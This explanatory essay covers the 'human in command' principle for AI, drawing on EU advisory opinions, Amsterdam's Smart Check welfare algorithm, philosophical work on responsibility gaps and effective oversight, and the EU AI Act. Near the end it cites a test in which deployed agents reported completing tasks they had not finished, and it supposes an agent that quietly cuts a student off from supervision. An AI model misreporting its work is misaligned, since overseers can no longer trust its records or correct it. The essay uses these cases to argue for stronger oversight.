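# Broad risk assessment of AI and the principle that humans stay in command of its deployment

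## What "human in command" means and how it was joined to a broad view of risk

"Human in command" is the principle that people should oversee the whole activity of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and its wider effects, decide whether, when and how to use it, and answer for the result. Governance texts often pair this principle with a demand for broad risk assessment, which covers what a system could do to people, jobs and institutions as well as whether the software works. European advisory bodies joined the two demands between 2017 and 2019. Other organisations use the same phrase for narrower ideas, and this difference can affect decisions about real systems.

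### A welfare office and its algorithm

Amsterdam's welfare department faced such a decision. When a resident applies for benefits, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, software to take over this first screening. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

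It was clear from the start that the model, trained on 3,400 past investigations, could learn whatever prejudice had shaped them. The first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants from non-Western countries as it was to wrongly flag Western nationals. The developers then changed the weight of different groups in the training data, and most of that gap disappeared in testing. Mathematical definitions of fairness conflict with one another, so they also had to choose one. Testing could not settle this question of values, and the city chose to spread wrongful investigations evenly across groups.

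*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register, describes who made each decision. One employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the final decision on the benefit. Staff could also refer an application that the software had not flagged.

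Above these desks sat a different decision, whether to run the software at all. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, told the city in March 2022 to discontinue the experiment. It argued that the experiment touched citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and used the model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom that obtained the code and aggregate results, found that new biases had appeared. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to face a wrongful flag, and Dutch nationals more likely than foreigners. Investigations mostly went up, while the chance of finding an application that deserved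 one barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the system. (The register entry still credits the model with better judgement than a staff member, which the pilot did not bear out.)

An employee could reject any single flag. Only the city could stop the flagging.

### The basic terms

In this field, a *risk* is a possible harm, described by how it could happen, how likely it is and how severe it would be. One risk of Smart Check was that an honest applicant would have to undergo a home visit because the model had misclassified an ordinary file. An *impact assessment* is a written study of whom a system could affect and how, normally done before deployment. Amsterdam did several, including one on data protection and one on human rights.

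The *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it in its own work. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides duties between them. Amsterdam was both, but a city that buys its software from a company is only the deployer and may know much less about how it works.

*Human oversight* covers arrangements for people to monitor, correct or stop an AI system. An *overseer* is the person whose job is to check the system's outputs or actions, and an *override* is a human decision that replaces or cancels an output. Overseers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. To guard against this, Amsterdam wrote work instructions against excessive trust in the model and trained employees in how to use its results.

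### The Committee's opinion of May 2017

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body in which employers, trade unions and other civil-society groups comment on EU policy. On 31 May 2017 it adopted an opinion on AI that it had drafted on its own initiative. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch former lawyer from the Committee's Workers' Group, led the drafting as rapporteur. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), its summary of the opinion, the Committee called for a broad approach to AI covering all its effects on society, good and bad.

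The EESC's *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of the Official Journal text, lists eleven areas of concern: ethics, safety, privacy, transparency, work, education and skills, inequality and inclusion, law and regulation, governance and democracy, warfare, and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). The committee thought superintelligence was important but complained that it was crowding out debate about the AI already in use. It also worried that five American companies held most of AI development, and that a technology that mainly rewards its owners could weaken labour relative to capital. At work, software could track employees more closely, make their jobs less interesting and let key skills decay.

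The Committee distinguished between the internal and external safety of AI systems. Internal safety covers whether the algorithm is well programmed, resists hackers, keeps running and does its task reliably. External safety covers whether the system stays safe in society, including in unfamiliar, critical or unpredictable situations, and what happens if it keeps learning after its release. The Committee wanted systems to be used only if they met requirements for both, and it wanted policymakers, specialists, businesses and civil society to write those requirements together.

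Smart Check shows why the second test is needed. More than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only around 7 percent of people. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this led the city to set the threshold for a flag too low, which the city could have fixed by raising it. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, and it became apparent only when the city used the model on live applicants.

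Near the top of the opinion, the Committee asked for a "human-in-command" approach in which people develop AI responsibly, machines remain machines and humans keep control of them at all times. In the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the press statement on the opinion, Muller gave this a wider sense than the ability to switch machines off. She said humans should be "in command of if, when and how AI is used", and should decide whether they want AI to do certain jobs, provide care or make medical decisions, and whether they will accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy. In the opinion, the Committee likewise asked society to determine which decisions it may hand to AI, which it may not, and when a human should step in.

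The members also applied the phrase to individual workers. In the chapters on work and education, "human-in-command" means that an employee keeps enough autonomy and control when working alongside a machine, and the members wanted employees to help develop such systems for that reason. From the beginning, then, the phrase covered both a society choosing its technology and a worker using a tool. The first kind of command doesn't guarantee the second, because a city may freely choose a system that leaves its caseworkers very little discretion.

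The most disputed point was legal personality. The European Parliament had proposed looking into an "electronic personality" for robots, which would let a robot be liable for damage it caused. On the day of the debate, Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) announced that members would express conflicting views on this question. The Committee opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI. It argued mainly that manufacturers would have less reason to prevent damage if the robot were liable instead of them. It also feared that people would abuse the new legal form.

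Supporters of legal personhood for machines pointed to limited companies, which are also legal persons. The Committee replied that there is always ultimately a responsible human being behind a company. That reply is too simple, since limited liability exists to shield owners from a company's debts, but the argument from incentives does not depend on it. The incentives argument also completes the idea of human command, because whoever decides to use a machine cannot then pass liability for the damage to the machine. The opinion passed by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions.

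The Committee conceded that nobody could yet judge AI's full effect on society, and it did not supply a method for doing so. Instead it proposed broad and critical monitoring, with representatives of many professions and interests watching for turning points. These could be technological, such as a sudden leap in what AI can do, or social, such as heavy job losses with no new jobs in prospect.

### From the opinion to the 2019 guidelines

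A year later Muller linked the two demands more closely by proposing that the degree of risk should determine who decides, according to *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* (Solal, 2018). She wanted a human to make high-risk decisions, perhaps with a machine's help. A machine could make other decisions, but only if a human could explain its reasons, which required a human to be "in command". Under this scheme, people must assess the risk before dividing decisions between humans and machines.

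Solal described Muller's 2017 text as a basis for the AI strategy that the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out in April 2018. By Muller's own estimate, the Commission took up her suggestions almost completely, but the Committee later complained that concrete measures were missing. The phrase "human in command" still spread. Larsson (2021) recounts in *AI in the EU* that the Commission appointed 52 experts to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines had no legal force, and the group stated that they were not legal advice.

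The experts listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first, human agency and oversight, contains the definitions that people still cite:

- *Human in the loop* means that a human can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. The experts added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- *Human on the loop* means that a human can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation.
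- *Human in command* means that humans can oversee the overall activity of the system, including its broader economic, societal, legal and ethical impact, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. They may decide not to use it at all, set how much discretion people keep while using it, or make sure that someone can override its decisions.

The clause about broader impact connects command to risk assessment. People cannot oversee a system's effect on, say, the income of those waiting for delayed benefits until they know what that effect is, so command in this sense requires a broad assessment. Assessment also depends on command, which includes the option not to use AI. A study that reveals serious harm achieves little if nobody who reads it has the authority to refuse the system.

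The group concluded from this that, other things being equal, the less humans can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. It also wanted developers of systems that could harm fundamental rights to assess that risk before they start building.

The three modes are different powers that people can hold at the same time, not increasing levels of human involvement. All three were present in Amsterdam. The employee who checked each flagged application was in the loop, the people who monitored the pilot were on the loop, and the city was in command when it chose to begin the pilot and again when it shelved the system. The employee's diligence could not make up for a bad decision by the city.

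The EESC's *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019) was a response to the Commission's plans, adopted in October 2019 by 198 votes to 1. In it, the Committee again asked for an approach to AI that covers technical, societal and ethical aspects. It insisted that people keep the freedom to decide differently from the system, and that workers learn to stop machines in an emergency. It also warned that oversight may not be enough to establish who is responsible, because machine-learning systems change regularly and nobody can explain their decisions in simple terms. The Committee therefore wanted explicit rules that assign responsibility to a person or a legal entity.

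### Two narrower meanings

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, took up the phrase in the same year. Its Global Commission on the Future of Work, led by Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Stefan Löfven of Sweden, recommended a "human-in-command" approach in *Work for a brighter future* (2019). Under this approach, people rather than algorithms make the final decisions affecting work. The commission had in mind employers who use software, sensors and wearable devices to direct and monitor their staff.

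The formula is clear, and a labour inspector could check it, but its weakness is the word "final". Amsterdam would have satisfied an equivalent rule for welfare throughout its pilot, because an employee always made the last decision on the benefit. Yet much of the harm to an honest applicant came from the investigation before that decision. The same could happen in a workplace where software selects the employees whom managers watch most closely and a manager signs every dismissal. The ILO's commissioners worried about such things and called for limits on surveillance, rules for the use of workers' data, and negotiation between workers and managers over the design of work, but they did not include these in their definition of command.

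Another usage demands much more of the individual. In *Human agency and oversight*, a white paper from the research centre Know-Center and the testing company SGS, Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023) equate human in command with "human autonomy", meaning that a person takes an active part in all decisions of the system. Their example is a calculator, where the user triggers every operation. On their scale this is the lowest degree of automation, below human in the loop, and it puts a very high load on the person. Yet they also describe command as supervision of a system's operation and its "deployment status", which is close to the EU experts' meaning. They acknowledge that the field's terminology is vague and inconsistent.

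If command means taking part in every decision, people cannot command any system that handles more cases than they can look at. This definition also leaves out the choice not to deploy a system. Oddly, a clerk who starts every operation of a program that management has imposed would be in command of it, but the management that could remove the program would not.

From here on, "human in command" means that humans oversee a system's whole activity and wider effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it. This is the EU experts' definition with Muller's "if" made explicit. The ILO's rule about final decisions and the involvement of a person in each output are forms of human oversight that those in command may choose to require. An organisation can therefore be in command of a system that runs for hours without anyone approving its outputs, provided that people chose that arrangement knowing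 the risks, keep watching what the system does, and can stop it.

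## The arguments for human command and the objections to them

Some people who want humans to stay in charge of AI want a person involved in every decision. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, concludes that the human in the loop should remain the "final and sole decision-maker". Human command in Muller's sense is less about individual decisions than about the choice to deploy AI. An argument that establishes one of these positions may not support the other.

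### Someone must answer for the harm

An old IBM training manual, which Zampaglione and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, quote, held that a computer should never make a management decision because nobody can hold it accountable. Philosophers have since worked this thought into an argument:

1. When a machine seriously harms someone, a person must be able to answer for it.
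2. Nobody can fairly answer for what they could neither control nor foresee.
3. So people should use such machines only where someone keeps enough control to answer for the harm.

*The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Matthias, addresses the second premise. Matthias observes that a device's manual normally determines who is responsible. By specifying what the device will do, the manufacturer hands control of it to the user. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

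A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible because no human controlled it or could foresee it. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't command the delay, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic.

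Matthias wanted law and moral practice to change, rather than putting humans back in control. He thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, and he dismissed the idea of having an expert confirm each result. One of his examples was software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available, which nobody would need if an expert could check every diagnosis.

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who should stand trial. The programmers may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict what a learning machine will choose. The officer who sent it is responsible if it is merely inaccurate, as an artillery commander is for stray shells, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the officer if it really chooses its own targets. Putting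 the machine on trial would be pointless, since punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using weapons that choose their own targets is unethical.

Sparrow's argument is weakest where it clears the officer of responsibility. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare the weapon to a child soldier. A child with a rifle is partly autonomous and not fully responsible, but the commanders who armed the child are clearly responsible for the killings. Entrusting a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is negligent, and negligent people are responsible for what follows. This seems a sufficient answer to Sparrow's case, because the decision that matters is the officer's choice to launch a weapon knowing that it may choose its own victims.

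A smaller gap remains, because autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which nobody deserves blame. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level. A once-in-300-years flood may still bring the bridge down without anyone being at fault. Similarly, a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it makes a few patients hallucinate is responsible for those cases but not necessarily to blame. Much then depends on who sets the tolerance level, and Simpson and Müller give that duty to public authorities.

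Other writers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage because a system that cannot respond to norms cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with designers, deployers and operators. Christian List, by contrast, thinks AI systems might bear responsibility themselves, as organisations do, according to *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* The EESC's argument from incentives against legal personality for robots is an objection to this view.

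Apart from List's, these denials weaken the case for having a person at the controls but strengthen the case for human command over deployment. If responsibility stays with whoever chose to use the system, that person needs the power to refuse to use it.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a person can owe an explanation for what an AI agent does without having had control over the individual act. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step instruction. In their example, the leader of a research group uses an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour, and it forwards a colleague's unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She never saw the message and perhaps could not have foreseen it, but they hold that she still owes the colleague an explanation because she had an earlier chance to take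 precautions against leaks. They call this duty to give reasons *strict moral answerability*. It is strict because it does not depend on fault, though her reasons may include a good excuse. The company that provides the agent may also owe an explanation, and neither duty reduces the other.

This closes the gap partly by asking for less. An explanation is not compensation, and Baum and colleagues leave open who must pay.

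Making a person answerable for a deployment may also help before anything goes wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which considers AI systems that write, defend and test software with no human involved, argues that people who know they will have to justify a deployment behave differently from a system optimised for a score. This is plausible, but it applies to the person who approves the deployment at least as much as to anyone watching the outputs.

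### Meaningful human control

If people must control a system to answer for it, what counts as control matters. In the debate over autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners agreed on the phrase *meaningful human control* before anyone had a detailed theory of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They deny that being in the loop is enough, since a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light goes on has very little control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual reasons why being in the loop isn't enough: the operator has limited knowledge and little time, and the way the system presents information can bias the decision.

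Their first condition, *tracking*, is that the system, including the people who operate it, must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation. The test is whether it would have behaved differently, and in the right way, if the reasons or the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It got good results by tracking the wrong property, the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

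The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. The same person must meet both requirements. The condition is not met if, for example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but consider its use the officers' responsibility, while the officers accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

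Amsterdam's Smart Check probably failed the tracking condition and met the tracing condition. The city wanted applications flagged because they deserved investigation, regardless of the applicant's sex. In the pilot, however, women were more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. This group statistic cannot prove that a particular woman would have avoided a flag if she had been a man, but it is good evidence that the flags depended on something other than the city's reasons, as the classifier's output depended on the snow. The developers had tested for prejudice, and the city shelved the system after the pilot, so at least one person involved probably understood both the model's limits and their own responsibility for using it.

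Neither condition requires a person to be involved at the moment of action. An officer who properly understands a weapon and carefully chooses the circumstances of its use could keep control of it even if nobody approves each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders in 2018 understood such weapons well enough. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. An officer who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions and is culpable for that reason.

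The word "relevant" is the difficulty, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify whose reasons a system should track, which was the dispute in Amsterdam. The city wanted to find irregular applications and spread the mistakes fairly, whereas the Participation Council thought the whole exercise disproportionate. A version of Smart Check that tracked the city's reasons perfectly would still not have tracked the council's.

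### What an overseer needs

The employee who checked each flag could in principle have repaired the tracking failure by rejecting the wrongful ones. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person in this position must meet:

- *Causal power*: the overseer can really change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does an objection that everyone ignores by default.
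- *Epistemic access*: the overseer knows enough about the system, the risk and the possible interventions to tell when to act and how.
- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is severely short of sleep may lack it. So may someone whose job is to watch a fleet of driverless vehicles, if so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist in charge of checking a university's admissions software could meet the other three conditions and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

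These conditions are all matters of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what makes someone morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is morally responsible for reducing a risk and wants to reduce it. If employers give overseers too little power, information or rest to do the job, they also lose the grounds for blaming them.

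People may blame the nearest human for a system that he or she could not control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The human takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

Elish's idea is an objection to the policy that people most often draw from the argument from responsibility, which is to put a person in the loop so that someone can answer for the result. That person may be only a scapegoat, and may not even feel responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. Having to answer for the result can also make people worse at the job. Sterz and colleagues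 suggest that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they cannot think of a good explanation for rejecting it.

One response is to ask people to accept responsibility voluntarily. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends this for cases such as a radiologist who defers to software without being able to tell whether it is right. The paper proposes that responsibility be shared, but if the hospital and the supplier do not accept their share, the radiologist will have volunteered to take the blame for the software's errors.

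It is better to trace responsibility back to whoever created the situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before flying, the pilot should check, or have others check, whether the system will allow the actions that duty may require, and its designers must make that check possible. If the designers did not, or if the people who inspect and maintain the aircraft failed in their duties, responsibility for a collision may move from the pilot to whoever failed. On this view, the crumple zone is an objection to badly designed oversight and unfair investigations, and a careful employer can avoid it. But an employer who cannot give overseers the first three conditions should not claim that a human is in control.

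### A second pair of eyes

Another argument for human checks is that they catch errors. Every AI system makes mistakes. A person who judges the same cases independently will make different ones, so they will catch some of the system's mistakes before those do harm.

A person who checks software's outputs will correct some errors but will also overturn some correct outputs. If the software gets 100 files out of 1,000 wrong, a checker who corrects 60 percent of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 5 percent of its correct results will fix 60 files and spoil 45, leaving 85 wrong. If the developers improve the software until it gets only 20 files wrong, the same checker will fix 12 and spoil 49, raising the number of wrong files from 20 to 57. The check reduces the number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*, where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share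 of wrong outputs that the checker corrects, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that the checker overturns. As the software improves, the checker therefore has to be better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones for the check to reduce errors.

Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that the people whose imperfections a system was meant to overcome end up supervising it. Critics such as Ben Green, who analysed 41 policy documents, point to a lack of evidence that people and systems reliably make better decisions together.

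It is also doubtful that overseers judge independently of the software. A judge who has seen a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it. One remedy is to have overseers make up their own minds before they see the output, though people like such systems less and the second judgement takes time. Another is to have the software return a set of possible answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. If the set contains one answer, the software decides, and if it contains several, a human picks one. Sterz and colleagues report that restricting the human's choice in this way made the joint decisions more accurate in certain tasks.

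The delay caused by requiring human approval may be the larger drawback. Sparrow expected air combat to eventually become too fast for humans to make the decisions. Weapons that wait for approval would then lose to weapons that don't, and the first country to drop the requirement would give every other country a strong incentive to follow. Civilian systems don't have to outpace an enemy, but *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) casts doubt on whether people can usefully review agents that make hundreds of decisions across a network.

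Human checks can also make decisions less consistent, since two applicants with identical files may get different answers from different employees. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a biased model can be consistent and still repeat the same unfair decisions in every office that uses it.

The argument for human command still holds in a limited form, because some mistakes are more serious than others. A city could let its employees cancel investigations that its software proposes but not start their own. A mistaken override would then let an irregular application through, while a correct one would spare an honest applicant a home visit. It takes measurement to find out whether a given group of overseers prevents more harm than it causes, and the result can change whenever the software does.

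### The dignity of the person judged

Some decisions seem to call for a human even if a machine would make them more accurately. According to the argument from dignity, anyone who gravely harms a person, or exercises serious power over them, owes them some recognition that their life matters. Only someone who can grasp what is at stake and accept responsibility for the decision can give that recognition, and because no machine can do this, a person should decide.

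Sparrow relies on the first of these premises. He thinks the least we owe an enemy is that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him, and that his relatives are entitled to know who made it and why. Without this, he writes, we treat our enemies "like vermin". The stakes are lower in a welfare office, but a woman whose home investigators visited only because a program flagged her could similarly complain that no person had considered her case before the visit.

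But human judgement often involves little recognition of the person being judged. An official who signs forty machine-written refusals in a morning has not recognised any of the applicants, and an applicant might sensibly prefer an accurate program to a hurried or prejudiced clerk. If respecting people means taking care not to wrong them, it is hard to see how choosing the less accurate judge respects them.

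A defender can reply that people are also owed a hearing, in which they can give a reason that nobody anticipated to someone who can understand it and change the outcome. Greater accuracy does not provide that. But this reply supports only a narrower conclusion, since a right to be heard before the harm is done does not require a human to make the first decision or to review decisions that nobody disputes. The argument is strongest in war, because people who have been killed cannot appeal.

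### Power that voters can take back

Public authorities must also answer to voters. In a democracy, officials may give people orders because those people can remove, at least indirectly, whoever is in charge. Voters cannot remove a model, so if its outputs determine whom the city investigates, someone they can remove must have chosen the model, must know what it does and must be able to withdraw it. Otherwise residents lose part of their control over the city without being asked.

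Defenders of automation can answer that nobody elected the caseworkers either, and that it is hard to see how they use their discretion. Smart Check at least left records, which Lighthouse Reports could use to calculate how much more often it wrongly flagged women. Such a bias would be much harder to establish in individual caseworkers.

This is a good reason to keep and publish records, and it shows that having a human at every desk does not by itself make power accountable. But someone still needs the authority to act on what is in the records. The choice of a fairness definition also decides who bears the burden of wrongful investigations, so voters should be able to punish the politicians who get it wrong. Voters can't do that if a supplier makes the choice inside a product that the city does not understand.

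But elections do little to protect the people such systems affect most. Benefit applicants are a minority, some may have no vote, and the Participation Council could only advise. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that people can contest what a system does to them only if institutions recognise their standing and they have the resources to use it. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports giving those affected a formal part in the decision, as well as having a politician sign the contract.

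### The worker's own judgement

The remaining argument is that employees have an interest in using their own judgement at work. Software that dictates each step takes this away and lets their skills decay, so they should keep real control over how they use it. The EESC counted this control as part of human command from the beginning. It may also help oversight, because *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that overseers are more likely to have the right intentions when their work is satisfying and motivating.

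Still, a worker's interest in a job cannot outweigh the job's purpose. If software finds more tumours than radiologists do, a radiologist's preference for reading scans unaided does not justify missing tumours the software would have found. Sterz and colleagues also mention that people in badly designed oversight jobs may override a system's outputs to feel needed.

That leaves a claim to a say in whether and how the employer introduces the software. The claim also has a practical basis, because a radiologist who no longer practises reading scans will eventually be unable to check the machine, which harms patients too.

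### Every decision, or the choice to deploy

Only the argument from dignity supports having a person take part in individual decisions no matter how good the system is. It covers only decisions that seriously affect someone, and giving that person a hearing will often be enough. The argument from error-catching can justify the same arrangement for a particular system, as long as its overseers do more good than harm. The arguments from responsibility, legitimacy and workers' autonomy mainly support having people decide on deployment, with the knowledge and authority to reverse it. They give no general reason to have someone approve each output. The risk of creating a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for failures they had little power to prevent, is a reason not to require such approval for appearance's sake.

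A person who reviews every decision can also miss harm that oversight of the whole system would reveal. Suppose the research leader's agent declines a student's meeting requests week after week because something more urgent always comes up. Each refusal is reasonable, so a person who approved them one at a time might approve them all. Only someone who looked at the whole series would see that the student had been cut off from supervision.

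Baum and colleagues therefore put most of the human work before and after the agent acts. The person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards she reads the record of what it did, looks for patterns and revises the instructions. Humans still intervene during the run, but mainly in situations she specified in advance.

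The obvious objection is that an organisation can write good instructions and hold regular reviews without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues admit that nothing in their scheme rules this out. The records may also be unreliable. The paper cites a test by Shapira and colleagues in which deployed agents reported completing tasks that the state of the system showed they had not completed. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should delay deploying a high-risk agent until they can make its conduct open to inspection and correction.

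## What laws, treaties and company rules require

Most rules on human oversight cover the person who checks an AI system's output. Fewer cover the decision whether to use the system, though that decision matters most for human command. The rules also differ in what they expect a human to be able to do and in who must make that possible: the company that sells the system, the organisation that uses it, or a government.

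### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans everyone from deploying AI for certain uses. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, since December 2026, apps that produce nude pictures of people without their consent.

The Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to *high-risk systems*, which are those used in a listed area or product. Examples are programs that score exams, sort job applications or rate borrowers. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably have counted as high-risk, since the list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits. A provider may argue that a listed system should be exempt because it only does preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but the Act doesn't allow this exemption for any system that profiles people.

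The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to manage risks continuously throughout the system's life. The provider has to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until what remains is acceptable. For most listed uses, the provider itself decides what is acceptable, and no outside body checks that decision before the sale. The duty covers only risks that better design, or better technical information for the customer, could reasonably reduce. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must therefore look for discrimination against women, but Article 9 does not require it to estimate how many recruiters the software will put out of work. The EESC had asked for a much broader assessment in 2017.

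Article 14 also requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it in use. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to reject or reverse an output, decide not to use the system "in any particular situation", and halt it safely. These abilities roughly match the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for oversight. The requirement to remain aware of automation bias is the weakest, because an overseer can be aware of the bias and still give in to it.

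The words "in any particular situation" matter, because they let an overseer set the system aside in one case but not withdraw it.

When software identifies a person at a distance, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where the second check would be disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in such work.

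The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time or workload, and it lets deployers organise the work as they like. An employer could therefore give a well-trained overseer forty files an hour and argue that it had complied, although a regulator might answer that "support" includes enough time to read them.

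Under Article 26 of the Act, if a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Public authorities also may not use a listed system that is not in the EU's database. Before introducing a high-risk system, employers must inform workers and their representatives, but Article 26 does not require them to ask for the workers' opinion or agreement.

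Article 27 comes closest to the decision to deploy. Before first using a listed system, some deployers must assess what it could do to people's fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* gives the contents of this assessment:

- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- what specific harm they could suffer
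- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to rate borrowers or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys software to reject job applicants has no such duty.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but does not have to wait for permission. Suppose a city finds that its system will probably send investigators to single mothers more often than to other applicants. It could record this, describe its complaints procedure, notify the authority and go ahead. Article 27 would not stop it, though discrimination law might. Data protection law is stricter. If an organisation's impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot sufficiently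 reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data, and the authority can forbid the processing.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum standard, so member states may demand more rigorous scrutiny before a public body deploys a system. They cannot add to the duties of providers, which are the same across the EU so that products can move freely.

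It is also unclear how an inspector would check that people can "effectively" oversee a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well the oversight works. An inspector can use a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer took a course, but needs an experiment to find out whether overseers press the button when they should. If regulators accept the checklist because it is cheaper, companies will mostly respond to Article 14 by adding stop buttons and certifying overseers.

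### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

None of these four articles applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the National Law Review reports entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

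A high-risk system in service before the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city that starts using AI to screen benefit applications in November 2027 could therefore have almost three years to comply, while a bank that starts using AI to score borrowers that month may never have to comply unless the system's design changes significantly.

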